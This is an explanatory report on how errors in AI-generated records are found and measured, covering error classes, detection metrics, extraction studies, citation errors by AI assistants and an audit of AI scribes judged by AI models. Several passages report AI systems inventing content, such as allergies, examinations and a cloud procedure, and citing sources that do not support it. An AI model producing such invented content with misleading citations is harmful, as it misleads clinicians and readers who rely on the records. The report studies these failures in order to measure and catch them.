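# Checking AI-generated records: how errors are found, and who checks the checker

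## The work, the chain of checks and the kinds of error

Hospitals, councils, companies and research groups depend on records such as clinical notes, ledgers, tables of results and ownership registers. Language models, which are programs that learn from large amounts of text to produce likely continuations of an input, now do a growing share of the work of making and maintaining these records. AI data work means using a language model to find, copy out, summarise or edit recorded information.

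Checking means looking for the errors in that work before another person acts on them. The checker may be a short program, a human reviewer or a second model (an AI judge). All of these make mistakes too, so anyone who relies on a checked record needs to know how good the checker is.

### Four jobs

Finding means locating something already written down. For example, a letting agent asks when a shop's lease ends, and a model searches a folder of 200 contracts and letters and returns a date.

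Copying out means moving values from one form into another without changing them. English councils hold decades of planning decisions as scanned pages and archived maps, and an officer can spend up to two hours turning one document into usable data, according to *Extract is here* (2026), a post by the housing ministry's digital team, MHCLG Digital, about an AI tool for the job.

Summarising means writing a shorter account of longer material. For example, a family doctor records a consultation, and a product called an AI scribe drafts the note for the patient's file.

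Editing means changing part of an existing document. For example, the treasurer of a sports club might give a model the year's ledger and ask it to split the expenses column into travel, equipment and hall hire. The model should leave everything else in the ledger unchanged.

What counts as an error depends on the job. When a model copies a reference number, any difference from the original is an error. A summary has to leave things out, so two careful people can disagree about whether a missing detail is a fault. A search can return an accurate date from the wrong document, such as last year's lease. When a model edits a document, most of the text is already correct, so the model can introduce errors in places nobody asked it to change. This kind of damage is usually called corruption, as in the title of *LLMs Corrupt Your Documents When You Delegate* (2026).

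### From source to later reader

The source is the material behind a record, such as a scanned page, a database or a recorded conversation. The record is the stored result. Between the source and the person who eventually relies on the record, the stages run like this:

source → model → record → checker → later reader

In an imaginary planning decision dated 14 March 1987, a council approves a workshop with parking for 12 cars, on condition that the owner keeps the hedge along the road. Forty years later, a model copies the decision from a scan into a table.

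Some errors occur before the model does any work. The typist in 1987 may have hit the wrong key, or the scanner may have cut off the last line. If the model then copies the page faithfully, a checker who compares the page with the table will find no discrepancy, even though the table is wrong about the workshop. The same thing can happen in speech. *Propagation of Interpreter Errors by Ambient AI Scribes* concerns consultations in which an interpreter mistranslates and the scribe drafts its note from the mistranslation. To catch such an error, a checker needs a source outside the chain, such as a second document, a site visit or the patient.

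The model can make errors, but software can also write the model's correct output into the wrong row or attach an accurate note to the wrong patient. Checkers add errors too, for example by "correcting" an entry that was already right.

The later reader is the last person who could notice an error, and often the least able to. A solicitor who looks up the workshop sees a row in a table but not the page it came from. She will spot a wrong number of parking spaces only if it conflicts with something she already knows.

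Finding an error therefore depends a good deal on whether the source is still available when somebody checks. A clinic that deletes its recordings once the doctor has signed the note removes the best evidence that the note omits a symptom. The record at the end of one chain also frequently becomes the source for another. If a model later uses the table to summarise parking provision across the district, a checker who compares the summary with the table will pass the wrong number. The number will then be harder to doubt because it has passed a check.

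### What each kind of error leaves behind

*Accuracy and Safety of AI-Enabled Scribe Technology* (Biro, Handley and colleagues, 2025) sorts the errors of AI scribes into omissions, additions, wrong outputs, and irrelevant or misplaced text. *One note in three* (Fox, Markham and colleagues, 2026) uses the same four classes to audit medical notes. The classes also apply to other records with small changes. For a table or ledger, for example, "wrong value" is a clearer name than "wrong output".

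| Class | What went wrong | In the planning table | What a checker can look at |
|---|---|---|---|
| Omission | The record lacks something that the source establishes | No entry for the hedge | Nothing in the record |
| Addition | The record contains something that the source does not support | A tree protection order that appears nowhere on the page | The extra entry |
| Wrong value | The item is in both, but the record has it incorrectly | 21 parking spaces | Two values, side by side |
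| Misplaced text | The content is right and the position is wrong | 14 March 1987 under "date received" | Correct words in an unsuitable field |

Biro and colleagues' last class is broader than the table shows, because it also includes text that is true and in the right place but not useful, such as lengthy detail irrelevant to the visit.

Many writers use "hallucination" to mean an addition, and some use it more broadly. *Evaluation of electronic health record-integrated artificial intelligence chart review* gives as an example of hallucination a summary that said "severe" where the patient had "moderate" aortic stenosis, a narrowing of a heart valve. Under the definitions above, that is a wrong value. The distinction has some practical use because a checker with the chart open can compare the two words, whereas to identify an addition the checker has to make sure that nothing in the whole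 source matches it.

An omission is an awkward kind of error to check for because it "leaves no text to point at" (Fox, Markham and colleagues, 2026, *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence*). The natural way to check a record is to look for each of its statements in the source. A checker could do that without a mistake and still miss a dropped hedge, because the hedge is not among the statements. To find it, the checker has to list what the source contains and look for each item in the record.

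That second procedure takes more work, since sources are usually longer than records, and it requires deciding what belongs on the list. A concise clinical note can properly leave out much of what the patient mentioned. Fox and colleagues therefore point out that requiring every fact in a conversation to appear in the note is a stricter standard than requiring the note to be adequate. Two audits with different lists will count different numbers of omissions in the same note.

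Relying on memory may also make omissions harder to catch than false statements. Biro and colleagues suggest that a doctor who reviews notes after several appointments has to recall what is missing, but only has to recognise what is wrong. This sounds plausible, but they did not test it. A reviewer who has the recording or transcript open has much less to remember.

### Fluent errors and garbled ones

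If the planning table gives the decision date as "l4 Mar5h 1987", anyone can see the error at a glance, and a three-line program that tests whether the field contains a date will catch it. If the table gives "14 May 1987" for 14 March, the entry looks fine and passes the program's test, so only a comparison with the page will reveal the error.

Traditional optical character recognition (OCR), the older technology for turning scans into text, tends to fail in the first way. It works from the shapes of characters, so a smudged "e" can come out as a "c". Vision-language models, which take in an image and generate text, use both the marks on the page and the patterns of ordinary text they learned in training, and those patterns can override the marks. *Do VLMs Read or Rewrite?* (Lee, Ak and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a page with the typo "prbolem", which such a model will often return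 as "problem". That correction is helpful in an email, but in a legal exhibit or a historical archive the misspelling may be part of the evidence.

Gardella, Mariño and colleagues (2026), in *When Low CER is Not Enough*, base their definition of hallucination on this difference. They class a misread letter as an ordinary recognition error, and a word as a hallucination if it fits the context but has no basis in the image or contradicts it. They argue that names and dates are especially prone to hallucination because the surrounding text does little to determine them. For example, thousands of surnames could follow "The applicant, Mr", so a wrong one reads as smoothly as the right one. Names and dates are also what people most often consult a record for.

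Translators have long distinguished fluency, which is how well a text reads, from adequacy, which is how much of the source's meaning it carries. Xiao, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Machine Translation Literacy*, constructed translations with each kind of fault. One turns a Spanish sentence about a string instrument into "Look at a bristle instrument in a showcase", and an English reader can notice that "bristle" is wrong without knowing any Spanish. In another, the Spanish says that the writer stepped on letters and signs in many languages, but the English begins "Write letters and signs". A reader without Spanish has little reason to suspect the mistake.

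A fluent error therefore gives readers no cue to return to the source, and they may also be inclined to trust it. Mao, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *When Readability and Source Retention Diverge*, cite earlier research in which people judged easier-to-process text more credible and higher in quality, regardless of its content. They also distinguish between having the source on the screen and being able to judge the output against it. A reviewer who cannot follow a dense legal page gains little from having it open next to a clear summary.

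### Detection rate, false alarm rate and precision

Three numbers measure how well a checker performs. For example, a checker might review 100 records, 10 of which contain an error, and either flag or pass each one.

| | Flagged | Passed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Records with an error | 8 | 2 | 10 |
| Sound records | 9 | 81 | 90 |
| Total | 17 | 83 | 100 |

The detection rate, also called recall or sensitivity, is the share of real errors that the checker finds, here 8 of 10, or 80%. The false alarm rate is the share of sound records that the checker flags, here 9 of 90, or 10%. Precision is the share of flags that are real errors, here 8 of 17, or about 47%.

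None of these measures is much use alone. A checker that flags every record has a detection rate of 100%, but it doesn't narrow down which records need review. One that flags no records raises no false alarms and is still right about the 90 records in 100 that are sound, so overall accuracy is a poor measure when most records are sound.

Precision also depends on how common errors are, even if the checker stays the same. If only 10 of 1,000 records are bad, this checker finds 8 of them, but it also flags 10% of the 990 sound records, which adds 99 false alarms. Precision falls to 8 in 107, or about 7%. Someone following up those flags will find nothing wrong more than nine times out of ten, and may well stop looking carefully. This problem gets worse as the model improves, because errors become rarer.

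A single detection rate can also hide differences between the error classes. If 8 of the 10 errors were wrong values and 2 were omissions, the checker in the table might have found every wrong value and neither omission. To fill in the table, somebody must also already know which 10 records are bad. The answers they treat as correct are the reference answers, and any mistakes in those affect all three numbers.

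### An error rate needs a unit

*Error Rates of Data Processing Methods in Clinical Research* (Garza, Williams and colleagues, 2023) gives the standard definition of an error rate in clinical research as the number of errors divided by the number of data values inspected. Researchers nevertheless report errors per record, per field, per 10,000 fields or as raw counts. A field is a single value, such as one date or one dose; a record may have dozens.

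The gap between these units is larger than intuition suggests. Suppose a model gets 1% of fields wrong, each record has 50 fields, and errors strike independently, so that one wrong field makes another no more likely. A record is entirely correct only if all 50 fields are, and the chance of that is 0.99 multiplied by itself 50 times. The share of records with at least one error is therefore

$$1 - 0.99^{50} \approx 0.39$$

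or about 39%. One vendor could advertise "99% accurate" and a critic could reply "wrong in two records out of five", and both would be describing the same output. For a field error rate $p$ and $n$ fields per record, the general form is $1 - (1-p)^n$. With 10 fields per record the answer is about 10%, and with 200 it is about 87%. Going the other way, a buyer who wants no more than 1% of 50-field records to contain an error needs a field error rate of about 2 in 10,000.

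The convenient assumption that errors are independent is often false. For example, a bad scan can cause errors in 20 fields of one record and none in the records next to it. If 1% of fields are wrong and each record has 50 fields, the share of records with errors could be as low as 1%, if every field in the affected records is wrong, or as high as 50%, if no record has more than one error. The field error rate alone is not enough to determine where a system falls in that range.

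Auditors who use the same unit may still count errors differently. If half the fields in a form are blank and the auditor leaves them out of the denominator, the error rate doubles. If a note names the wrong drug, one auditor may count one error, a wrong value, while another counts two, the omission of the right drug and the addition of the wrong one. Garza and colleagues warn that differences in counting can change a reported rate by a factor of two or more.

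## Errors in finding and copying out data

To copy a page into a table, a system has to recognise the characters, work out which record and field they belong to, and convert each value to a standard form. Any of these steps can fail, and later steps rarely correct earlier errors. When a system looks something up, it also has to show where the answer came from, and it can do this badly even when the answer is right.

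### From page to table

In *The American Medical Directory Panel*, Dahl, Li and colleagues (2026) tried five ways of copying out the 1912 and 1921 editions of a national register of US doctors. Each doctor's entry is a line or two of abbreviations under the name of a town. In the 1921 edition, "b'75" means born in 1875, and "Md.7,'09" means graduated in 1909 from the medical school numbered 7 in Maryland.

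The software must first recognize the text, and if it reads '75 as '76, the result is still a believable birth year. Some documents never reach this step. *Leveraging LLMs to Streamline the Review of Public Funding Applications* (Marques, Duarte and colleagues, 2025) describes a system for checking claims under a Portuguese scheme that reimburses people for energy-saving home improvements. Applicants uploaded about 880,000 documents, and roughly 10% were in file formats that the system did not support. Staff received a warning about these and had to read them themselves. The system performed worse on blurry scans, but staff received no warning about those.

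Next, the program assigns each piece of data to a field. The register prints a town's name once, as a heading, and the doctors who practised there may appear in another column or on another page. A program that misses the heading puts all of them in the wrong town, even if it reads every entry correctly.

A model can also attach a real value to the wrong subject. Nong, Du and colleagues (2026), in *The Data Problem in Software Vulnerability Analysis*, used a language model to draft a database describing 111 research papers on software security flaws. For one paper, the model recorded a dataset size that appeared in the paper but described somebody else's dataset.

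Normalisation puts values into a standard form so that people can count and compare them. For example, '75 becomes 1875, and two spellings of a school code become one. A rule that places every two-digit year in the twentieth century would wrongly give our doctor a birth year of 1975. Normalisation takes more judgement when each value has to fit a fixed list of categories. Nong and colleagues' model sometimes classed a dataset as "real-world" because the dataset's creators had used that phrase, although the survey had a stricter definition.

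Normalisation can also correct earlier errors. In the 1921 register, a rule for cleaning up county names raised agreement with a manual transcription from about 91% to about 97%. But Dahl and colleagues chose the rule by comparing results with that same transcription, so it might help less with a different register.

### What a second reading adds

The manual transcription dates from 2022. Two people independently typed each entry, and a third resolved the differences. Dahl and colleagues compared all five workflows against this transcription, using 903 pages from 1912 and 1,036 from 1921, with about 124,000 entries in each year.

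Recall here is the share of records in the typed transcription that a workflow recovered. Precision is the share of the workflow's records that matched one in the transcription. The team matched records by page and name, and used state and city to settle ties, so a record can count as recovered even if its graduation year is wrong.

| Workflow | What it worked from | 1912 recall / precision | 1921 recall / precision |
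|---|---|---|---|
| Language model (Gemini 2.0 Flash) | Page images and text from Azure, a commercial OCR service | 94.42% / 94.89% | 94.13% / 94.11% |
| Fixed script | Azure text | 97.36% / 97.54% | 97.45% / 96.72% |
| Combined table | Output of the language model and the script | 97.80% / 97.72% | 98.28% / 98.04% |
| Open model (DeepSeek-V4-Flash) | Azure text | 95.87% / 97.73% | 95.09% / 96.06% |
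| Open model with open OCR | Text from Chandra, an open-source OCR model | 93.58% / 96.49% | 92.73% / 94.92% |

The fixed script beat Gemini on both measures in both years. Coding agents wrote the script's rules, so this compares two ways of using AI, having a model read every page and having a model write a program that applies the same rules to every page. Gemini 2.0 Flash was an old model, which Google withdrew in June 2026, and a newer one might narrow the gap.

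Gemini did particularly badly on towns. In 1921 it agreed with the transcription on city 86% to 89% of the time, compared with 95% to 97% for the script. Its birth-year errors were mostly omissions. Dahl and colleagues looked at the 1,893 birth years on which only the script agreed with the transcription, and Gemini had no matching record for 1,798 of them. Its medical-school errors were mostly wrong values. Of 7,106 such cases, only 1,955 were due to a missing record, and in the rest Gemini had the right doctor but a different school.

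Combining the script with Gemini, which read the same pages, gave the highest recall, but most of the records the script missed were still missing. In 1921 the script missed 3,169 of the typed records and the combined table missed 2,135, about a third fewer. In 1912 the reduction was about a sixth.

One likely reason is that the two readings were only partly independent. Gemini took the biographical details from the page image, but it took towns and names from the same Azure text that the script used. If Azure drops a doctor's name, both systems are likely to miss the doctor. Dahl and colleagues therefore treat agreement among the workflows that share this text as weaker evidence than agreement among independent readings. Text recognition also affects the result. When they switched the open model from Azure to Chandra, recall fell by more than two percentage points in both years, although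 they also changed how the software split pages into columns.

These figures measure agreement with the typists, who may also have made mistakes. For 1921, the combined table contained 2,445 records that the team could not match to the transcription. The machine may have misread or invented some of them, and the typists may have skipped others. Telling these cases apart requires checking the original pages.

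The typists also worked from poorer scans and marked some passages as illegible, so the main comparison leaves out pages with known gaps. When Dahl and colleagues included those pages, precision for 1921 fell by about 1.6 points for every workflow, because entries that a machine read but the typists had skipped were counted as errors.

They give a simple formula for the problem. Suppose the machine gets a value wrong with probability $e_m$ and the transcription gets it wrong with probability $e_r$. If the errors are independent and the two never produce the same wrong value, the probability that they agree is

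$$A = (1 - e_m)(1 - e_r)$$

If the machine and the transcription agree 98% of the time, the machine could be wrong 2% of the time and the transcription perfect, or each could be wrong 1% of the time. If they share some errors, agreement will be higher than the formula predicts, and the machine will look more accurate than it is.

Projects may accept this uncertainty because the price is low. Azure and Gemini together cost about €0.03 per page, compared with €14.70 for manual double entry. The €0.03 covers only processing charges, not engineering or human review.

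### Errors that cluster

Nong and colleagues checked 372 values in 31 of their records and found 19 wrong, or 5.1%. All 19 were in a field called "provenance", which recorded whether people or AI had written the code in a dataset. The software had filled in "mixed" by default. The correct entry was "human" for 15 of the papers and "AI-generated" for the other four.

This is a systematic error, one that repeats because it has a single cause. The 19 wrong values affected 19 of the 31 records, or 61%. Random errors at the same rate would have affected about 47% of records, given an average of 12 checked values per record. The other fields in those records had no errors, but a count of the datasets that mix human and AI code would have been far too high. Random errors can partly cancel out in a large count, but errors from a wrong default all push it in the same direction.

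The same property makes such an error easy to fix once somebody notices it. Nong and colleagues corrected the field throughout the database. The 5.1% applies only to these 31 records, which came from a second drafting process. In an earlier round of checking, the team changed at least one field in 31 of 68 records but did not log the individual changes, so there is no comparable rate per value.

Errors can also cluster by document. Li, Deslandes and colleagues (2026), in *Who Fails Where?*, had three language models extract 185 fields from each of 49 ultrasound reports on endometriosis, a disease in which tissue similar to the lining of the womb grows elsewhere in the body. The best model got 86.0% of fields right on average, but on a few reports it scored below 65%, getting more than 60 fields wrong in each. Some of those reports had an unusual layout that set off a series of mistakes. Others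 contained many negative or conditional findings, and the model's errors built up as it worked through them.

### How people do at the same work

A research assistant who extracted the same fields from the endometriosis reports by hand scored 98.4%, getting about 3 fields wrong per report. The best model got about 26 wrong per report.

Li and colleagues found that the assistant and the model tended to make different kinds of errors. The assistant rarely misunderstood a report but sometimes broke the rules for entering data. A common mistake was reading a nodule's three-dimensional measurement correctly but not splitting it across the three fields provided. The model scored 97.3% on dates and 92.7% on numbers, but 80.0% on free text and 77.3% on categories, where it had to handle negation and recognise different terms for the same finding.

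This pattern can help decide which fields a person should check first. It is weaker evidence that the model is better than a person at anything, since Li and colleagues describe its accuracy on dates and numbers as near-human. Categories make up 157 of the 185 fields, so the scores by type also imply an overall average of about 78%, but the study reports 86% and does not explain the difference.

The scoring may overstate the accuracy of both the assistant and the model. Li and colleagues counted a field as correct when the extraction and the reference both recorded that the report did not mention it. A single ultrasound report probably omits many of the 185 fields, so many would be easy to get right. Dahl and colleagues, by contrast, excluded values that were blank on both sides.

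The study is small, with one clinic and apparently one assistant. Privacy rules limited it to models that could run on the team's own computer, the largest with 20 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model). Its results may therefore not carry over to larger commercial systems. When the researchers told the best model which seven fields mattered most clinically, its average accuracy rose only from 87.0% to 88.8%.

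Garza and colleagues pooled error rates from clinical research papers published between 1978 and 2008, before anyone used language models for this work, which provides a broader baseline for human error.

| Method | Pooled error rate per field |
|---|---|
| A person finds the values in a medical record | 6.57% |
| Software scans a completed form | 0.74% |
| One person types from a form | 0.29% |
| Two people type from the same form | 0.14% |

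The highest rate is nearly 50 times the lowest. Someone typing from a form copies a value from a labelled box, while someone working from a medical record has to find the value among pages of notes, decide which of several blood pressure readings to use, and fit it to the study's definitions. Error rates for work from medical records alone ranged from 0.7% to about 28%.

Error rates here also depend on what counts as an error. *Evaluating Data Abstraction Assistant, a novel software application for data abstraction*, the plan for a trial of a data-collection tool, cites an estimated error rate of about 30% when one person working alone collects results from journal articles. That estimate counted any discrepancy from the reference, however small, and did not vary with the person's experience.

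Whether a model is "better than human data entry" therefore depends heavily on which human task it is compared with. Taken at face value, the best endometriosis model's error rate of 14% is about twice the pooled rate for finding values in medical records and a hundred times the rate for double entry. The first comparison is much fairer, because the model also had to find and interpret the values. Even so, the research assistant did far better than the pooled rate on the same reports the model read.

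### How much work is left

Buyers often want to know how much checking they can drop, which an accuracy rate does not directly measure. In the Portuguese reimbursement scheme, a language model (GPT-4o) extracted values such as the total on an invoice, and the system compared them with what the applicant had typed. It marked matching items as needing no verification and flagged the rest for a member of staff to check.

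Marques and colleagues evaluated about 7,000 of these results from 200 applications. They judged 88% accurate, which leaves roughly 840 with some kind of error. They estimated that staff could skip manual checking for 76%.

The 76% includes both correct results and results with obvious errors, such as a misplaced digit or incorrect capitals, on the reasoning that a reviewer would recognise these errors at once. The results with errors save time only if somebody still reviews them. An organisation that loaded the 76% straight into a database would import the errors too.

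The two percentages are also difficult to reconcile. If every accurate result needs no manual check, the share needing no check should be at least 88%. The system may correctly report a mismatch that a person still has to resolve, which could explain the difference, or the 76% may be an average across sections of the application that differ in size.

Marques and colleagues report that the system missed few real discrepancies. They call a missed discrepancy a false positive and an unnecessary warning a false negative, which is the opposite of what many readers will expect. Missed discrepancies matter more than unnecessary warnings in a scheme that pays out public money. Most of the remaining errors were minor, and some came from files that the model could not read properly.

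### The answer and its citation

When a model looks something up, it usually returns an answer and a citation, and either can be wrong when the other is right. The letting agent's question about the shop's lease, discussed earlier, is an example.

| | The cited document supports the answer | The cited document does not support it |
|---|---|---|
| The answer is right | The model takes the date from the current lease and cites that lease | The date is right, but the model cites a letter about the roof |
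| The answer is wrong | The model cites last year's lease, which does give that date | The model makes up a date and cites the current lease |

An agent who opens the cited document will catch a made-up lease date. If the date is correct but the record cites a letter about the roof, she will see that the letter does not mention the lease, but she may then wrongly reject the date. If the date comes from last year's lease, finding it there will reassure her, and she can catch the mistake only if she knows that a newer lease exists.

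*Who is the Agent to Blame?* (2026) gives examples from an AI research system in which one model takes notes on sources and another writes the report. In one case, the note-taking model invented a procedure for Google's cloud software, including commands, and cited real documentation that does not contain the procedure. In another, it gave figures for pension funds' investments in infrastructure that appeared in its other input documents, but cited only an OECD report that does not support them. Both the figures and the citation ended up in the final report. A citation can also name a source that does not exist, as in court filings that rely on invented cases.

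*News Integrity in AI Assistants*, an account by DW, one of the participants, describes a study of how well AI assistants answer questions about the news. Journalists from 22 public service media organisations, working in 18 countries and 14 languages, assessed more than 3,000 responses from ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity. The European Broadcasting Union, which ran the study with the BBC, reported that 45% of responses had at least one significant issue (EBU, 2025). It found serious sourcing problems, such as missing or misleading attribution, in 31% of responses, and major accuracy problems, such as invented details or outdated information, in 20%. At least a quarter of responses therefore had a significant issue but no major accuracy problem.

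Results differed widely between products. The EBU and BBC found significant sourcing issues in 72% of Gemini's responses and in fewer than 25% of every other assistant's, so the overall figure of 31% is not typical of any of the four. The figures also depend on how serious a problem must be to count. The News International's *AI assistants distort news in nearly half their responses, EBU–BBC study finds* reports that 81% of responses had a problem of any size. These results are for the products of 2025, although Markowska (2026), in *Jak sztuczna inteligencja przeinacza wiadomości. Analiza PBC*, describes a Polish repeat of the study that produced similar findings.

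A 2026 audit of Google's AI Overviews, the AI-written answers above its search results, measured separately whether the answers were correct and whether the linked pages supported them. The start-up Oumi carried out the audit for the *New York Times*, analysing 4,326 searches based on a standard set of factual questions. The Decoder's *Google's AI Overviews are correct nine out of ten times, study finds* reports that 85% of answers were correct with Google's Gemini 2 model and 91% with Gemini 3. Over the same period, the share of correct answers that the linked pages did not fully support rose from 37% to 56%.

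Multiplying these figures gives the share of all answers that were both correct and fully supported. That share fell from about 54% to about 40%, even though accuracy improved. A model can answer from what it learned in training and attach a link that only roughly fits. That would explain the pattern, but the audit's figures cannot confirm it. "Fully supported" is a strict standard, since a page that backs up most of an answer still fails it. Google disputes the study, saying it has "serious holes".

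Few people regularly follow chatbots' links. In the Reuters Institute's 2026 survey, 4% of respondents across 27 markets said they always or often click through from a chatbot to the original source, compared with 19% for search engines, according to The Decoder's summary, *More people get news from AI chatbots, but trust remains low*.

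## Errors in summaries and notes, and why published rates disagree

Two people checking a copied birth year will nearly always agree on whether it is right, but they may well disagree about what a summary should have included. Researchers who publish error rates for summaries have to decide which faults count, and they have done so very differently. *MEDAI-LLM-SUMM*, a reporting checklist for studies of medical summaries, cites a review of 30 studies in which hallucination rates ranged from 1.47% to 61.6%.

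Some of that range must reflect real differences between models and tasks. *One note in three*, the August 2026 audit whose error classes appeared earlier, is unusually helpful for explaining the rest, because Fox and colleagues also measured how much their counting method affected the result.

### Three AI scribes, 142 consultations

Fox and colleagues work at Composo, a London start-up that sells software for assessing the accuracy and quality of AI applications, according to McKay's *Composo Secures $2M to Help Enterprises Evaluate AI Applications*. According to Composo's documentation, a customer submits a model's output with a written criterion, and the software returns a score and an explanation. Such a company gains when AI errors look common, so the audit's method deserves a close look. The team used none of Composo's commercial products in the audit and published its prompts, verdicts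 and code.

The researchers put the same 142 consultations through three commercial scribes, labelled A, B and C. Of these consultations, 57 were recordings of British family doctors with actors as patients, 45 were simulated outpatient visits from the US, and 40 were scripts the team wrote, most with details that scribes tend to mishandle. Scribe A produced two notes for each consultation it covered, using two templates, and the others produced one, for a total of 565 notes. No scribe had access to a patient record.

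A language model, Claude Opus 5, then went through every note 12 times. It looked for one kind of error, such as a wrong dose, in each of eleven passes, and for anything else in the twelfth. It proposed 13,678 candidate errors in total. The same model rated 7,780 of them unimportant, and the team dropped those without auditing them.

The remaining 5,898 candidates went to a panel of two models, Opus 5 again and GPT-5.5. Each read the whole transcript and the whole note, and was told to reject the candidate if there was any defensible reason to. They agreed to uphold 423 candidates and reject 4,663. A third model decided the 812 on which they disagreed and upheld 195, bringing the total upheld to 618.

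Of the 565 notes, 177 (31.3%, 95% confidence interval 27.0% to 35.6%) contained at least one upheld error. Clinicians who checked samples of the upheld errors blind accepted nearly all of them. Several passes could report the same error, so the 618 findings include duplicates. Fox and colleagues estimate that there were about 265 distinct errors, although a cruder way of grouping the findings gave between 352 and 529.

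The overall error rate of 31.3% also depends on the mix of notes. The rate was 43.4% for the British recordings and 13.5% for a small set of scripts written by someone who did not know about the planted difficulties. Scribe A supplied half of all the notes and had errors in 21.3% of them, compared with 40.4% for B and 42.3% for C. Weighting the three products equally would raise the overall rate to about 35%. Fox and colleagues decline to rank the products, partly because A received text transcripts while B and C received audio.

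Testing a scribe without the patient's record can also cause errors. In one consultation the patient's name is inaudible, and Scribe C called the patient "Gemzar", a brand of chemotherapy drug. It also turned "yesterday" into 9 August 2026, the day before the team played the recording. A scribe connected to a hospital's records would normally have the patient's name and the date of the visit.

Without the invented identities and the invented dates of this kind, the share of notes with an error falls to 24.8%. These two groups made up 137 of the 618 findings, but only 37 of the 177 notes with an error had no other errors. The rate for a scribe connected to the record could be higher or lower than 24.8%, because access to the record might fail to prevent some of these errors or might prevent others as well.

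### What the scribes got wrong

Wrong outputs made up 33.5% of the upheld findings, additions 29.3%, omissions 23.1%, and misplaced or irrelevant text 7.4%. The team's sorting program could not classify the other 6.6%. Wrong outputs include incorrect doses and dates, facts attributed to the wrong person, symptoms recorded as denied when the patient had reported them, and plans recorded as already carried out.

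Some of the strangest additions were in notes of telephone consultations. In one consultation, the doctor says they would normally examine the patient at this point but cannot. Scribe C's note still has a physical examination section that describes the patient's rash. Scribes B and C made this type of error in ten consultations. The description may be accurate, but a later doctor will give more weight to a rash that a colleague saw than to one that a patient described over the phone.

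Allergies and medicines were the largest group of errors, with 111 findings across 33 consultations and all three products. Most of the examples are easy to check against a transcript. Scribe B halved a paracetamol dose, and Scribe C replaced ibuprofen with nifedipine, a blood-pressure drug nobody had mentioned. In a consultation about chest pain, the doctor asked about allergies and the answer was inaudible on the recording, but Scribe B noted an aspirin allergy. Doctors commonly give aspirin when they suspect a heart attack, so this entry could lead someone to withhold it.

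The third case is harder to classify. A doctor proposed a thumb spica, a type of splint, then immediately changed the plan to a wrist brace. Scribe A recorded "Thumb spica applied", treating the withdrawn suggestion as the final decision. A checker who searches the transcript for "thumb spica" will find it and may pass the note. Two products made this mistake, but only in this one consultation, so nobody knows how common it is.

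Scribe A also repeatedly left out the diagnosis. In one case, the doctor told the patient that the symptoms suggested gastroenteritis, and the note included the advice that followed but not the diagnosis. All 53 findings of this kind came from Scribe A, in both of its templates, which suggests a fault in the product's note format that its maker could probably fix.

Under a written clinical rubric, 476 of 617 graded findings counted as critical, meaning they could plausibly change a patient's care or safety. Two rounds of filtering had already removed most of the minor errors, so this proportion is less alarming than it would be in a random sample of scribe errors.

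### A strict and a lenient count of the same notes

In their second experiment, Fox and colleagues had Opus 5 rejudge the 1,295 candidate errors in 115 of the notes. They changed only the instruction, keeping the same model, notes, transcripts and settings.

Under the original, strict instruction, the model had to reject a candidate error if it was a paraphrase, a normal documentation convention, a justified clinical inference or clinically unimportant, and to reject it when in doubt. Under the lenient instruction, it had to uphold anything a reasonable reviewer would want corrected before the note entered the record, even if it was "minor, arguable, or a matter of documentation practice". "Strict" and "lenient" refer to how much proof a candidate needs, so a strict reviewer finds fewer errors and makes the scribe look better.

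| Instruction to the same model | Candidates upheld | Share of candidates | Notes with at least one upheld error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strict | 121 of 1,295 | 9.3% | 27.8% |
| Lenient | 1,023 of 1,295 | 79.0% | 96.5% |

The share of notes counted as having an error could therefore be 28% or 97% for the same notes, depending on the review instruction. By comparison, adding the second model and the tiebreaker to the strict review raised the share of candidates upheld by only about one percentage point. The change of instruction moved 902 candidates from rejected to upheld and none from upheld to rejected.

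The instruction given to reviewers affects the results much more for some kinds of error than for others. The strict panel upheld 4.3% of the sampled candidate errors involving text under the wrong heading, while the lenient review upheld 88.5%. Both positions are reasonable, because an allergy recorded under "social history" is still in the note, but a nurse who looks only under "allergies" will miss it.

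The choice of standard also affects comparisons between products. The strict panel upheld a share of candidates about four and a half times as high for the worst scribe as for the best. Under the lenient instruction, the ratio was only 1.2, and B and C changed places in the ranking. Comparing two scribes under one standard is better than comparing their vendors' brochures, but a hospital could still get a different ranking under another standard.

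The two instructions differ in how serious an error must be, whether documentation practice counts, and what to do when unsure. Because the team changed all three together, the experiment can't show which had the largest effect. Fox and colleagues also chose instructions near the two ends of the scale, and two ordinary auditors would probably disagree by less. The sample also included no deliberately false candidates, so some of the 1,023 may reflect the model's tendency to agree more than real faults in the notes.

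The effect also appears outside medicine and without AI judges. In the European Broadcasting Union and BBC study of AI assistants, discussed earlier, the share of responses with a problem nearly doubled when minor problems were counted along with significant ones. Those responses answered questions about the news, often drawing on several articles, so they are only roughly comparable to a summary of one conversation.

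### Why omissions dominate some audits

Omissions made up 23.1% of the errors in this audit. Fox and colleagues compare it with studies in which omissions made up between 54% and 86%. In one of these, by Biro and colleagues, medical residents read scripts of 11 real visits aloud with a researcher playing the patient, while two commercial scribes listened. The residents found 127 errors in 44 draft notes, and 31 of the notes (70%) had at least one. Anderson, Mohan and colleagues (2025) tested five scribes on 14 simulated visits, and Kernberg, Gold and Mohan (2024) had ChatGPT-4 write notes from transcripts.

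| Study | Who decided what was an error | Omissions as a share of errors |
|---|---|---|
| Fox and colleagues | AI judges told to reject if they could | 23.1% |
| Biro and colleagues, product B | The residents who had read the script | 54% |
| Anderson and colleagues | Graders with a rubric for each case | 76.3% |
| Biro and colleagues, product A | The residents who had read the script | 83% |
| Kernberg and colleagues | Two clinical experts with a list of key facts | 86.3% |

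The strict panel explains much of the low figure at the top. It upheld 32.2% of candidates about wrong doses and measurements and 24.6% of those about invented content, but only 6.1% of those from the search for omissions. The panel could check a dose against the transcript, but to uphold an omission it had to decide that the fact belonged in the note, and its instructions were to reject when in doubt. If it had upheld the 1,284 candidates from the search for omissions at the same rate as invented content, there would have been about 316 instead of 78, enough to make omissions the largest class.

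The panel also counted a fact as present if it appeared anywhere in the note. When GPT-5.5, one of the two panel models, reviewed 40 of the rejected omissions, it attributed 10 of the rejections to this rule. Some other annotation schemes count a fact as missing unless it is in the right section, so they record many cases of misplaced text as omissions.

The error count also depends on what the auditor treats as the source. In *Propagation of Interpreter Errors by Ambient AI Scribes*, two scribes carried 11 and 12 of an interpreter's 20 errors into their notes. The interpreter left out 9 details, of which 6 were also missing from one scribe's notes and 7 from the other's. An auditor who compares the notes with the interpreter's English will count none of these as omissions, although the patient mentioned them.

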